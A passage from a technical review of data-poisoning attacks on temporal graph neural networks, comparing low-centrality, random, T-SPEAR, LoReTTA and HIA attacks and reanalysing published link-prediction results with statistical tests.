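where $P_k(v \to u \mid t)$ is the probability that a walk of $k$ steps from $v$ ends at $u$, using only interactions before $t$. Among walks of the same length from the same node, the less time-consuming ones are more probable. "Time" here means the node's own activity: waiting at a node multiplies a walk's weight by a factor $\beta < 1$ for each interaction that the node has in the meantime. If no walk of length $k$ exists, that term is zero.

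Suppose four people exchange three messages, with A and B talking at 9:00, B and C at 10:00, and C and D at 11:00. Without the times, the messages form a chain, A–B–C–D, in which A and D are equivalent, as are B and C. If a walk must follow the messages in time order, it can go from A to D, but from D it can only reach C.

Take $\alpha = 0.85$ and let walks follow a message in either direction. D gets 1 for the walk of length zero that starts there. A one-step walk from C ends at D half the time, which adds 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. The only two-step walk from B also ends there and adds 0.85² = 0.723, and the three-step walk from A adds 0.85³ = 0.614. The total is 2.76. B gets 1 + 0.85 × 1.5 = 2.28, because no walk of two or more steps ends at B. The factor $1-\alpha$ is the same for everyone, and $\beta$ has no effect here because there is never a choice between a long wait and a short one. Scaled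 to add up to 1, the scores are:

| Person | Neighbours | Static PageRank | Temporal PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.175 | 0.151 |
| B | 2 | 0.325 | 0.241 |
| C | 2 | 0.325 | 0.317 |
| D | 1 | 0.175 | 0.292 |

The two lowest-scoring people are A and D under static PageRank but A and B under the temporal version. Static PageRank closely tracks degree, whereas temporal PageRank can rank a node with one recent neighbour above a node with two earlier ones. Low static PageRank is therefore a poor substitute for low temporal PageRank in tests. It is also unclear whether the temporal score would pick better victims. B's temporal score is low because little can reach B through walks that move forward in time, but the attention models average over B's past interactions, and B has more of those than D.

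### What temporal models learn in practice

Some of these predictions assume that the models use their inputs as their designs allow. Hayes, Schumacher and Strohmaier (2025) tested this in *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?* for eight models, including TGN, JODIE and TGAT but not DySAT. In one experiment, they gave all the training edges the same timestamp. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a model scores a real edge above a false one, on Wikipedia and on Enron, a dataset of company emails. Random guessing would give 0.5.

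| Model | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, one timestamp | Enron | Enron, one timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.908 | 0.904 |
| JODIE | 0.969 | 0.954 | 0.936 | 0.853 |
| TGAT | 0.968 | 0.522 | 0.756 | 0.488 |

TGAT's score fell to chance, probably because TGAT only uses interactions from before the prediction time, and with a single timestamp there are none during training. TGN's attention should have the same problem, yet its score hardly changed, so its memory alone seems to have been nearly enough. If so, the memory calculation describes TGN better than the attention calculation does, and low degree should help the attacker less. However, the AUC is an easy test. Rossi and colleagues found that TGN did much better with attention over neighbours than with memory alone, and that removing the memory lowered average precision by nearly four points.

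To test the effect of recency, Hayes and colleagues built graphs with ten time steps and placed each random edge in only one step. The trained models gave edges from early and late steps about the same score, except that TGAT scored earlier edges higher on one set of graphs. This supports the assumption that an old false edge counts as much as a new one while it stays in the sample. The result is compatible with the finding that TGAT gives less attention to older edges in real data, because favouring recent edges doesn't help a model when the edges are random.

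The models were also slow to learn repetition. When the same snapshot was repeated, TGN and TGAT soon scored its edges higher than other pairs, and JODIE took longer. But even after 50 repetitions, all three misclassified a surprising number of pairs. So 50 identical edits may protect an editor like Carla less than the 1/10 share suggests.

Fei and colleagues measured how well a method without any training can predict links. They used personalised PageRank, in which the walker's jumps always return to the node whose next link is being predicted, and halved the weight of past interactions after a fixed period. This method ranked first on nine of 14 datasets. Its MRR (multiplied by 100) was 89.2 on Wikipedia, where earlier results for TGN, JODIE and TGAT were 82.2, 76.5 and 72.7. On UCI it scored 78.8, and the three models scored 45.3, 51.4 and 31.5.

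Removing the decay lowered validation MRR from 72.6 to 51.4 on UCI and from 90.7 to 85.4 on Wikipedia, but barely changed it on a Reddit dataset. Old interactions can therefore be much less informative than new ones, but how much less depends on the dataset. The best way to count repeated interactions also varied. On Wikipedia, weighting each page by its latest edit worked better than adding up all the edits, while on Reddit adding up the interactions worked better, so an attacker shouldn't expect any single definition of temporal degree to work everywhere.

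Given the gap on UCI, TGN, JODIE and TGAT evidently leave much of that dataset's structure unused. A model that gets little from the real edges has less performance to lose when an attacker adds false ones. Low-degree and random edges should therefore both do less damage on UCI than on Wikipedia, which would also make any difference between the two attacks harder to detect.

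## The first test on temporal graphs

Lee and colleagues tested low-centrality attacks on temporal models mainly as baselines for their new attack, T-SPEAR, which uses a trained model to choose false edges. They knew of no earlier attack on continuous-time graphs, so they wrote five simple ones, two of them modelled on Structack.

### Four constraints on every attack

All the attacks obey the same four constraints, which are meant to keep the false edges from standing out:

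- The number of false edges is at most a fixed fraction of the number of real ones, 30% in the main results.
- The timestamps of the false edges follow the distribution of the real timestamps, so busy hours get more false edges than quiet ones.
- Both endpoints must have taken part in one of the last 1,200 interactions.
- Each node can receive only a limited number of false edges at a time, because a sudden jump in a node's degree is easy to detect.

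To save computation, Lee and colleagues add the edges in batches. For each batch of 600 real interactions, the attack adds 180 false edges, with endpoints taken from the previous 600 interactions. The last column of the table shows the average time that 600 interactions cover, calculated from each dataset's size and duration.

| Dataset | Nodes | Interactions | False edges at 30% | Time covered by 600 interactions |
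|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9,227 | 157,474 | 47,242 | 2.9 hours |
| MOOC | 7,144 | 411,749 | 123,524 | 1.1 hours |
| UCI | 1,899 | 59,835 | 17,950 | 1.9 days |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 5,881 | 35,592 | 10,677 | 31 days |

The activity rule excludes dormant nodes, however few neighbours they have. In the earlier example of three Wikipedia editors, the attacker could not use Emil, who has been away for three weeks. Dan, who joined an hour ago, would normally qualify, and Carla, who last edited this morning, probably would too. "Low-degree" in this study therefore means having few neighbours compared with other recently active nodes. "Recently" means within a few hours on Wikipedia and MOOC, and within a month or two on Bitcoin-OTC.

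The rule could help or hurt a low-degree attack. The earlier predictions imply that the newcomers it leaves should suit attacks on attention models, but that the users it removes, who have long gaps between interactions, should suit attacks on TGN and JODIE. The random baseline is subject to the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but it can't show whether linking dormant nodes would have worked better.

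### How each attack chooses its edges

If $|N(u)|$ is the number of distinct neighbours that node $u$ has had so far, the attacks work as follows:

- RANDOM links two nodes at random.
- STRUCT-D looks for pairs with the smallest sum of neighbour counts, $|N(u)| + |N(v)|$.
- STRUCT-PR looks for pairs with the smallest sum of PageRanks.
- PA looks for pairs with the smallest product of neighbour counts, $|N(u)| \cdot |N(v)|$. The name is short for preferential attachment, the tendency of well-connected nodes to gain more links.
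- JACCARD looks for pairs that have the fewest neighbours in common, as a share of all their neighbours.

T-SPEAR needs more computation. The attacker first trains a TGN on the clean data as a stand-in for the unknown victim model. This TGN estimates how likely each pair of eligible nodes is to interact at the time of the attack, and T-SPEAR adds the least likely edges. The attacker doesn't have to know much about the victim. When the victim was also a TGN, the attack still worked with stand-in representations half or four times as long as the victim's.

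STRUCT-D and STRUCT-PR choose nodes by centrality, as Structack does, but don't try to pair dissimilar ones. On the four citation networks, pairing by Katz similarity accounted for between a quarter and just over half of Structack's gain over random edges. JACCARD is the nearest equivalent in the temporal test, but it can't run on Wikipedia or MOOC, where edges only join users to pages or course units. On UCI and Bitcoin-OTC, it lowered MRR by 7.5% on average, and random edges lowered it by 7.6%. Most random pairs in a sparse graph have no neighbours in common, so choosing pairs by Jaccard similarity differs little from choosing them at random.

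### The effect of one-to-one matching

Lee and colleagues found that when T-SPEAR took only the least likely edges, the same few nodes appeared repeatedly, which damages the predictions for those nodes but may not lower the overall score much. They therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, as Structack does, to pair up all the eligible nodes so that the total likelihood is as low as possible and no node is in two pairs. If one matching has fewer than 180 edges, they repeat the step without the edges already used. T-SPEAR then keeps the 180 least likely edges from all the matchings. All the baselines except RANDOM use the same procedure, with their own score in place of the likelihood.

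For STRUCT-D, this can make the choice of edges depend on how the software breaks ties, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose three editors have 1, 2 and 10 neighbours, three pages have 1, 5 and 20, and the attacker needs two edges. However the algorithm pairs the editors with the pages, the neighbour counts add up to 39, so every matching is equally good. If it pairs the editor with the fewest neighbours with the page with the fewest, and so on up, the sums are 2, 7 and 30, and the attack keeps the first two edges, both between poorly connected nodes. If it pairs them in the opposite order, the sums are 21, 7 and 11. The attack then keeps the edges with sums of 7 and 11, the second of which involves the editor with 10 neighbours.

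The same holds for STRUCT-PR, since it also minimises a sum. When one side has more eligible nodes than the other, the algorithm does leave out the best-connected nodes on the larger side, and the final selection from the pool also favours low-degree nodes. But if the code follows the description, neither attack reliably links the least connected nodes to each other. Hussain and colleagues avoided this problem by first choosing the lowest-centrality nodes and then pairing them.

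PA has a different problem. The pairing does affect a total of products, which is smallest when the largest number goes with the smallest, so the matching links well-connected nodes to poorly connected ones. In the example, the best matching has products of 1 × 20, 2 × 5 and 10 × 1. The attack keeps the last two edges and drops the editor with only one neighbour. Even without the matching, a product penalises hubs less than a sum does. An edge between nodes with 1 and 20 neighbours has the same product as one between nodes with 4 and 5, although the sums are 21 and 9. So although PA is described as a low-degree rule, many of its edges probably have a well-connected node at one end, where a single false edge has little effect.

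MOOC leaves the least choice of nodes. It has only 97 course units, so a matching has at most 97 edges, and the attack needs at least two rounds to collect 180 edges. If at least as many students as units are active, every active unit enters the pool in every round. A low-degree rule can then choose among the students but has much less choice among the units.

RANDOM obeys the limit on false edges per node but does not use the matching. Some of the difference between it and the other attacks could therefore come from how evenly they spread their edges rather than from centrality.

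### Results

Lee and colleagues split each dataset by time into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and poisoned all three parts. They trained the four models on the poisoned data and averaged the results over five runs. They computed the test score on real edges only, but the validation score also included the attacker's edges. Because they used the validation score to decide when to stop training and which version of each model to keep, the procedure favors versions that predict the attacker's edges, which may add to the damage.

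The table gives the MRR, multiplied by 100, at a perturbation rate of 30%. Lower numbers mean a more damaging attack.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Random | PA | STRUCT-D | STRUCT-PR | T-SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | TGN | 80.5 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 66.9 | 60.0 |
| | JODIE | 63.2 | 36.3 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| | TGAT | 57.0 | 41.4 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 40.8 | 40.7 |
| | DySAT | 66.6 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
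| MOOC | TGN | 61.8 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 50.3 | 53.2 | 48.2 |
| | JODIE | 37.4 | 23.8 | 29.3 | 26.2 | 26.6 | 22.8 |
| | TGAT | 11.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| | DySAT | 18.4 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| UCI | TGN | 44.2 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 42.9 | 41.6 |
| | JODIE | 24.9 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| | TGAT | 16.3 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 14.6 |
| | DySAT | 71.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
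| Bitcoin-OTC | TGN | 48.3 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 45.2 |
| | JODIE | 34.6 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 28.9 |
| | TGAT | 21.8 | 18.6 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 17.1 |
| | DySAT | 84.7 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 78.8 |

Results for TGN, the model Lee and colleagues concentrated on, vary by dataset. On MOOC, low-centrality edges clearly did more damage than random ones. STRUCT-D's lead over random edges was 5.1 points, about three times the spread between runs. On Bitcoin-OTC, the lead was 1.2 points for STRUCT-D and 1.8 for STRUCT-PR, neither much more than the spread of the random baseline (1.3). On Wikipedia and UCI, neither attack did more damage than random edges.

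Changing the model can reverse the result. Against JODIE on MOOC, random edges did more damage than either low-centrality attack, by more than two points. STRUCT-D and STRUCT-PR also differ more than two versions of the same idea should. Against TGAT on MOOC, STRUCT-PR did more damage than random edges and STRUCT-D did less, while on UCI STRUCT-D did more and STRUCT-PR did less. In both cases the two attacks differ by at least one point, although the spreads are at most 0.4. The paper doesn't specify whether the five runs shared one poisoned dataset. If they did, the spreads don't include variation from which false edges the attack added.

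Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025) later compared their own attack with the same baselines in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, but their table almost certainly repeats some of these results rather than replicating them. For TGN on MOOC, their averages for the clean data and for all five attacks in the table above match those of Lee and colleagues to the last digit. The averages that Lee and colleagues reported for JODIE on MOOC also reappear, but under Reddit. For TGN on Wikipedia, only the random baseline differs, at 72.0 instead of 66.0, which makes STRUCT-D appear to beat random edges by 5.6 points, where Lee and colleagues found no advantage.

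### Where the average gain comes from

Lee and colleagues summarise each attack by its average loss, which is the percentage drop from the clean MRR, averaged over all 16 combinations of dataset and model. The table also gives this average for each dataset. The last row uses Hit@10, the percentage of real edges that the model ranks in the top ten.

| Average loss (%) | Random | PA | STRUCT-D | STRUCT-PR | T-SPEAR |
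|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 23.3 | 25.3 | 25.0 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| MOOC | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 26.1 |
| UCI | 7.3 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 7.8 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| All four, MRR | 14.7 | 14.9 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| All four, Hit@10 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 13.3 |

Much of the advantage of linking low-centrality nodes comes from Bitcoin-OTC. Without that dataset, STRUCT-D's gain over random edges falls from 1.6 percentage points to 0.8, and STRUCT-PR's falls from 1.7 to 0.3. On Bitcoin-OTC, STRUCT-PR did slightly more damage than T-SPEAR without using a trained model.

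Bitcoin-OTC may suit these attacks for two reasons. Its window of recent activity covers a month or more, so the attacker can choose from a wider range of nodes. Traders also have little reason to rate the same person repeatedly, so a low-degree trader should have a short history, unlike many low-degree Wikipedia editors.

The results for DySAT fit the earlier prediction that low overall degree should matter little when a model uses short snapshots. Averaged over the four datasets, STRUCT-D's gain over random edges is 0.3 percentage points for DySAT, compared with 1.4 for JODIE, 2.0 for TGAT and 2.6 for TGN. The order of the other three is less reliable because the results for TGN and JODIE differ so much on MOOC. Without that dataset, JODIE would have a larger gain than TGN.

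PA's poor average also depends heavily on MOOC. About three quarters of the gap between PA and STRUCT-D comes from two results on that dataset, for TGN and JODIE, and PA's five runs against JODIE had a spread of 3.9 points. On the other three datasets together, PA beat random edges by 1.4 percentage points and STRUCT-D beat them by 2.3. On Wikipedia, PA did more damage than random edges against all four models. Linking well-connected nodes to poorly connected ones is a plausible reason for PA's weakness, but the experiment isn't strong evidence for it because so much depends on two results.

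T-SPEAR does much better than the low-centrality attacks overall. It has the lowest MRR in 11 of the 16 cases, though Lee and colleagues suggest it is the best attack in all of them. They attribute its success against TGN and JODIE to these models' memories, which unlikely edges should distort. However, T-SPEAR's gain over random edges is larger for TGAT, which has no memory, than for JODIE (5.3 versus 3.7 percentage points). It is largest for TGN (6.7 points), perhaps because the attacker's stand-in model is also a TGN.

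### Could the gain be due to chance?

An average over datasets can give a few results too much influence. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, warns against relying on such averages because scores on different problems may not be comparable. Here, a difference of 0.6 points counts as 5% for TGAT on MOOC but as less than 1% for TGN on Wikipedia.

The attacks can also be compared by how often each does more damage than random edges. Of the 16 cases, STRUCT-D did more damage in nine, the same in three and less in four. STRUCT-PR did more in ten, the same in two and less in four. PA's counts are the same as STRUCT-D's, although its average is lower.

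The sign test gives the probability $p$ of a record at least this lopsided, in either direction, if each attack were equally likely to win. Demšar recommends splitting ties evenly and ignoring one if their number is odd. That gives STRUCT-D 10 wins out of 15 ($p = 0.30$) and STRUCT-PR 11 out of 16 ($p = 0.21$). Each would need 12 wins for significance at the 5% level. T-SPEAR beat random edges in all 16 cases ($p = 0.00003$).

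This doesn't show that low centrality has no effect. The sign test ignores the size of each difference, and Demšar points out that it rarely detects a difference unless one method wins almost every time. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Demšar prefers, gives more weight to larger differences. On the MRRs in the table, it gives a $p$ of about 0.10 for STRUCT-D and 0.11 for STRUCT-PR, which is suggestive but still not significant.

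Both tests also wrongly treat the 16 cases as independent. Four models share each dataset, and the baseline attacks don't depend on the victim model, so the models may have trained on the same false edges. It would be safest to count each dataset as one case, but there are only four. An attack that won on all four would still have a $p$ of 0.125, so a test by dataset couldn't reach the 5% level, even for T-SPEAR.

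Measured by Hit@10, STRUCT-D beat random edges in 12 of 16 cases, while STRUCT-PR won eight and lost eight. STRUCT-D's 12 wins are just enough for significance by Demšar's table, though an exact calculation gives $p = 0.08$. Some of these differences mean little, because DySAT's Hit@10 is at least 97.8% on UCI and Bitcoin-OTC under every attack, and several attacks raised TGN's Hit@10 on Bitcoin-OTC above its clean value. Lee and colleagues also caution that Hit@10 may be unstable because they used the validation MRR to choose which version of each model to keep.

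### What "partial effectiveness" means

Lee and colleagues don't define the phrase. They observe that linking low-centrality nodes is an effective attack, and conclude that low-degree attacks from static graphs are partly effective on dynamic ones. They cite Structack and *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* as examples of such attacks, although the second is not a low-degree attack. They don't compare the low-centrality attacks with random edges in that passage.

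STRUCT-D and STRUCT-PR are "partially" effective in that they lower MRR almost everywhere, but random edges alone account for about 90% of the average MRR loss. Choosing low-centrality endpoints adds the remaining tenth, which is about 40% of what T-SPEAR adds by training a model.

The share due to random edges was lower on static graphs, at roughly 60% of the accuracy loss on Cora under the best versions of Structack. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the temporal test used a different task, different models and six times the perturbation rate. A high rate leaves less to gain from choosing endpoints carefully. On Wikipedia, the attacker adds nearly six false edits per editor, more than twice the number of different pages the average editor has really edited. Even randomly chosen editors can therefore have more false neighbours than real ones, whereas Structack usually gave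 each chosen node a single false edge.

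## Later tests, and attacks that target central nodes

Pal and colleagues reran the attacks that Lee and colleagues had tested, but added the false edges only to the training data. The false edges can therefore do damage only by changing what the model learns or by remaining in a node's history when testing begins.

### Low-centrality edges in the training data

Pal and colleagues call STRUCT-D and STRUCT-PR "Degree" and "PageRank". Their appendix defines Degree as choosing the pairs with the smallest sum of neighbour counts, so it is a low-degree attack. The perturbation rate was again 0.3, but as a share of the training edges, which gives about 12,600 false edges on UCI instead of 17,950.

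They replaced Bitcoin-OTC, where low-centrality edges had worked best, with Enron, which has 125,235 emails among only 184 employees. DySAT and TGAT ran out of memory on MOOC, so 14 combinations of dataset and model remain. The table gives the MRR, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Random | PA | Low degree | Low PageRank | T-SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
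| Wikipedia | TGN | 80.5 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| | JODIE | 63.2 | 50.3 | 48.9 | 48.2 | 48.0 | 51.2 |
| | TGAT | 57.0 | 44.9 | 44.1 | 45.1 | 44.6 | 43.8 |
| | DySAT | 66.6 | 60.2 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 60.4 | 59.5 |
| MOOC | TGN | 61.8 | 31.9 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 31.1 | 32.1 |
| | JODIE | 37.4 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| UCI | TGN | 44.2 | 30.9 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 28.9 | 30.9 |
| | JODIE | 24.9 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 19.8 |
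| | TGAT | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 10.8 |
| | DySAT | 71.3 | 28.1 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 31.3 |
| Enron | TGN | 27.9 | 27.6 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| | JODIE | 22.0 | 20.8 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| | TGAT | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 23.0 | 22.9 |
| | DySAT | 24.3 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 24.1 | 19.6 | 25.2 |

Low-degree edges lose nearly all their advantage over random ones against TGN. The two attacks differ by at most 0.4 points on Wikipedia, MOOC and UCI, which is within the spread between runs. Lee and colleagues had found a gap of 5.1 points on MOOC. T-SPEAR also loses its advantage, differing from random edges by at most 0.4 points on all four datasets.

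Enron is the exception, with a gain of 1.7 points for low-degree edges. Poorly connected nodes are unlikely to explain this gain, because Enron has hardly any. The attack adds about 26,000 edges to a graph with 16,836 possible pairs of nodes, so the average employee takes part in nearly 290 false emails.

Low-degree edges did more damage than random ones in nine of the 14 combinations and less in five. PA and the low-PageRank attack each had the same nine-to-five split against random edges. A sign test on that split gives $p = 0.42$. The average loss was 24.9% of the clean MRR for random edges, 26.3% for low-degree edges and 25.1% for low-PageRank edges. T-SPEAR's average loss was 23.8%, lower than for random edges, mostly because of one odd result for JODIE on UCI.

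The low-degree attack's average gain of 1.4 percentage points is close to the 1.6 in the earlier study, but much of it now comes from JODIE. The gain averages 2.9 percentage points on JODIE, 1.7 on TGN, 0.3 on TGAT and 0.2 on DySAT. DySAT's short snapshots would explain its small gain. The large gain on JODIE is more surprising, because JODIE doesn't combine information from a list of neighbours. It does use the time since a node's last interaction, and nodes with few neighbours also tend to interact rarely, so this may be how the attack gets its advantage. The evidence is thin, though, because JODIE's largest gap is 2.1 points on Wikipedia, where runs vary by about 2 points.

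Two of the low-PageRank attack's scores on Enron look wrong. The attack seems to raise JODIE's MRR from 22.0 to 26.7 and lower DySAT's to 19.6. Both scores are clear outliers among the attacks that add edges. Pal and colleagues may have swapped the two numbers, but swapping them back changes the average loss by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Why losses can't be compared across studies

The difference between the two studies' losses can't be treated as the effect of poisoning the test period, because Pal and colleagues probably copied their clean scores from the other study. All ten clean scores that both studies report for Wikipedia, MOOC and UCI agree to the last digit, which almost never happens with separate training runs. Pal and colleagues' attacked scores come from their own runs, so any other difference between the two set-ups would be counted as damage from the attack.

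The two studies probably differed in some other way too. On Wikipedia, random edges did less damage to three of the four models than in the earlier study, as one would expect when the attacker poisons less data. On UCI and MOOC, they did far more. The drop in DySAT's MRR on UCI grew from 6.0 points to 43.2, and the drop in TGN's on MOOC grew from 6.4 to 29.9. Training on poisoned data and testing on clean data might itself lower a model's performance, but it would be odd for that effect to be so small on Wikipedia.

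Pal and colleagues also used the five simple rules to delete training edges instead of adding them. On Enron, every rule raised the MRR of every model. The clean models scored between 22.0 and 27.9, and the attacked ones between 39.1 and 53.8. Deleting edges at random raised TGN's MRR from 27.9 to 41.0. Gains this large suggest that the clean and attacked models were not evaluated on the same test, although losing some old emails might help a model slightly.

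Comparisons are therefore most reliable between attacks of the same kind, tested on the same dataset and model within one study, such as adding edges between low-degree nodes versus adding random edges. The percentage losses above are less reliable because they depend on the models' scores without an attack.

### LoReTTA: replacing influential edges

The attack that Pal and colleagues designed, LoReTTA, deletes real edges and puts false ones in their place. It needs no stand-in model:

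1. Score the training edges, for example by adding up the two endpoints' degrees in the graph as it stood at that time.
2. Delete the edges with the *highest* scores.
3. For each deleted edge, add a false one between two recently active nodes that have never interacted, at a time drawn from the distribution of real timestamps.
4. Choose these edges so that each node gains about as many interactions as it lost.

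The last step means that the false edges also end at central nodes, so when LoReTTA scores nodes by degree, it is close to the reverse of a low-degree attack. If a page with 100 edits loses 30 and gets 30 false ones in their place, 30% of its history is false. Adding 30 false edits without deleting any would make 23% of its history false.

The paper is inconsistent about how many changes LoReTTA makes. It limits deletions and additions combined to 30% of the edges, but it also describes deleting the full 30% and then replacing each deleted edge. If the second description is right, LoReTTA makes twice as many changes as the attacks it is compared with.

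Pal and colleagues tried 16 ways of choosing what to delete, including random choice. The replacement step is the same in all of them, so random choice is the right baseline for testing whether central edges are better targets. The table shows TGN's MRR. The last column is for a version that chooses timestamps instead of nodes. It computes every node's temporal PageRank at each timestamp, uses cosine distance to measure how much the scores change between consecutive timestamps, and deletes the edges at the timestamps where they change most.

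| Dataset | Clean | Random deletion | Highest degree | Highest PageRank | Greatest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 54.1 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 17.2 | 15.4 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Enron | 27.9 | 27.5 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 20.3 |

On MOOC and Enron, deleting edges between well-connected nodes does much more damage than deleting random edges. On UCI the choice makes no difference, and on Wikipedia deleting random edges does more damage. Since Wikipedia editors mostly return to the same page, deleting edits on the busiest pages may leave the best predictor, each editor's own history, largely intact.

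An experiment in which attackers saw only part of the training data gave a similar result. When the attacker saw 20% of the Wikipedia training data, choosing edges by degree left TGN with an MRR of 60.8. When the attacker saw 80%, the MRR was 67.1, so the attack was weaker with more data. Pal and colleagues suggest that the extra edges deleted in the second case are redundant or noisy. The UCI results contain another inconsistency. TGN scored 35.4 when the attacker saw 80% of the training data, but the main results give 17.5 for an attacker who saw all of it.

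The average loss of 29.47% reported in the abstract also needs careful reading. It averages one figure per dataset (Wikipedia 31.5, MOOC 42.0, Enron 15.6, UCI 28.8), and these figures match TGN's largest falls in MRR points. As percentages of the clean score, the falls on MOOC, UCI and Enron are between 56% and 68%. The Wikipedia figure matches the fall caused by a simple deletion baseline (from 80.5 to 49.0). LoReTTA's best result on Wikipedia is a fall of 26.5 points.

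Pal and colleagues support their comparison with sign tests that count how many of up to 11 baselines LoReTTA beats on each dataset and model. On Enron, every variant they highlight beats all 11, which gives $p = 0.0005$. But the baselines aren't 11 independent trials, because five are the deletions that raised MRR above its clean value and several others are closely related to each other. On Wikipedia, no variant reached significance against any model.

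### HIA: nodes that grow fast or connect communities

Jeon and colleagues also combined deletions with additions in their High Impact Attack (HIA), which poisons the training data. Like T-SPEAR, it trains a TGN as a stand-in for the victim. It then ranks the nodes by

$$\text{Impact}(v) = 0.5\,\Delta d_v(t) + 0.3\,C_B(v) + 0.2\,d_v^{\text{intra}}$$

where $\Delta d_v(t)$ is how fast the node's degree has grown recently, $C_B(v)$ is its betweenness, and $d_v^{\text{intra}}$ is its number of neighbours inside its own community. Fast-growing nodes receive 60% of the budget, and nodes that connect communities receive the rest.

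HIA deletes edges that touch a high-ranking node and to which the stand-in gives a very high likelihood (above the 85th percentile). It adds edges to which the stand-in gives a very low likelihood (below the 10th percentile of unconnected pairs). The stated rule for additions has no centrality condition, so mainly the deletions target central nodes.

The score ranks pages by growth rather than size, so a page that goes from 5 editors to 25 in a day outranks one that has had 500 for weeks. This is a little like the earlier link-prediction calculation, where the best victims were new users who stay active. But the score measures absolute growth, so a newcomer with three neighbours still ranks below a busy page.

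Across five datasets and four models, HIA lowered MRR by 35.6% on average. The average loss was 23.7% for T-SPEAR, 19.1% for low PageRank, 18.5% for low degree and 14.7% for the random baseline, which Jeon and colleagues describe as adding or deleting edges at random. The low-centrality attacks seem to beat random changes by about four percentage points, more than twice the advantage that Lee and colleagues found.

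Part of this comes from the repeated results in the table. On Wikipedia, the random scores for both TGN and JODIE are higher than in Lee and colleagues' table (for JODIE, 46.3 instead of 36.3), while JODIE's scores for PA, low degree, low PageRank and T-SPEAR all match. Restoring both original values cuts the low-degree attack's gain from 3.8 percentage points to 2.6.

The scores on LastFM (data from a music service) and Bitcoin appear to be new. On these datasets, the low-degree attack did more damage than the random baseline in seven of eight cases and the low-PageRank attack in all eight, with average gains of 3.7 and 4.7 percentage points respectively. These are the most favourable of the later results for low-centrality attacks. However, most of the gaps on LastFM are smaller than the spread between runs, and if the random baseline included deletions, the gaps don't come from the choice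 of endpoints alone. It is also unclear which rule produced the new low-degree scores. Jeon and colleagues cite Structack for the attack but describe it as linking nodes with the fewest *common* neighbours. That is a different rule, and on a sparse graph it is close to linking nodes at random.

They also tested whether a simpler choice of nodes would do as well, by replacing HIA's ranking with random nodes or with the highest-degree nodes. These are the MRRs for TGN:

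| Dataset | Random nodes | Highest-degree nodes | HIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 55.9 | 63.4 | 46.3 |
| Reddit | 68.3 | 71.8 | 49.5 |
| MOOC | 46.7 | 42.2 | 38.0 |
| LastFM | 23.0 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| Bitcoin | 26.9 | 26.6 | 20.1 |

Targeting hubs works worse than targeting random nodes on Wikipedia and better on MOOC, as it did for LoReTTA. The agreement is reassuring because each study made the comparison with its own code. Jeon and colleagues say that targeting hubs fails on Wikipedia and Reddit because the old hubs there are saturated, so they prefer nodes with recent growth. On LastFM, plain degree did more damage than HIA, although they state that HIA consistently outperforms such rules.

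The mix of node types seems to matter little. On Wikipedia, using the whole budget on fast-growing nodes gave an MRR of 46.8, and using it all on nodes between communities gave 47.9. Both are within the spread of HIA's result, 46.3 ± 2.1.

### When to make a change

Lee and colleagues' false edges follow the real distribution of timestamps, so their experiments can't show whether some moments are better than others for adding false edges. Attacks on snapshot graphs offer more evidence, though the attacker usually knows much more in those attacks.

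In *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models* (Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023), the attacker has the trained model and may change only edges that touch a chosen target. A cap prevents suspicious bursts: if $A_t$ is the table of edges in snapshot $t$, and $A'_t$ is the same table after the attack, then

$$\lVert A'_t - A_t \rVert \le \epsilon \, \lVert A_t - A_{t-1} \rVert$$

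so the number of changes in a snapshot is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the changes that really happened since the previous one. The attack, TD-PGD, treats each possible change as a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers by gradient steps to increase the model's loss, and finally rounds them to actual edge changes that respect the cap.

TD-PGD did the most damage in eight of nine link-prediction tests. The simple baselines were random changes and a rule called Degree, which adds or deletes edges at the highest-degree nodes. The comparison did not test low-degree endpoints, and the node-classification targets were the best-connected nodes of each class.

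Sharma and colleagues also tested an attacker that must commit to the changes in each snapshot before the next one arrives. This attacker was up to five times as effective as the two simple rules, and against one model on UCI it came close to an attacker that had all the snapshots in advance. It did poorly in two of the nine tests.

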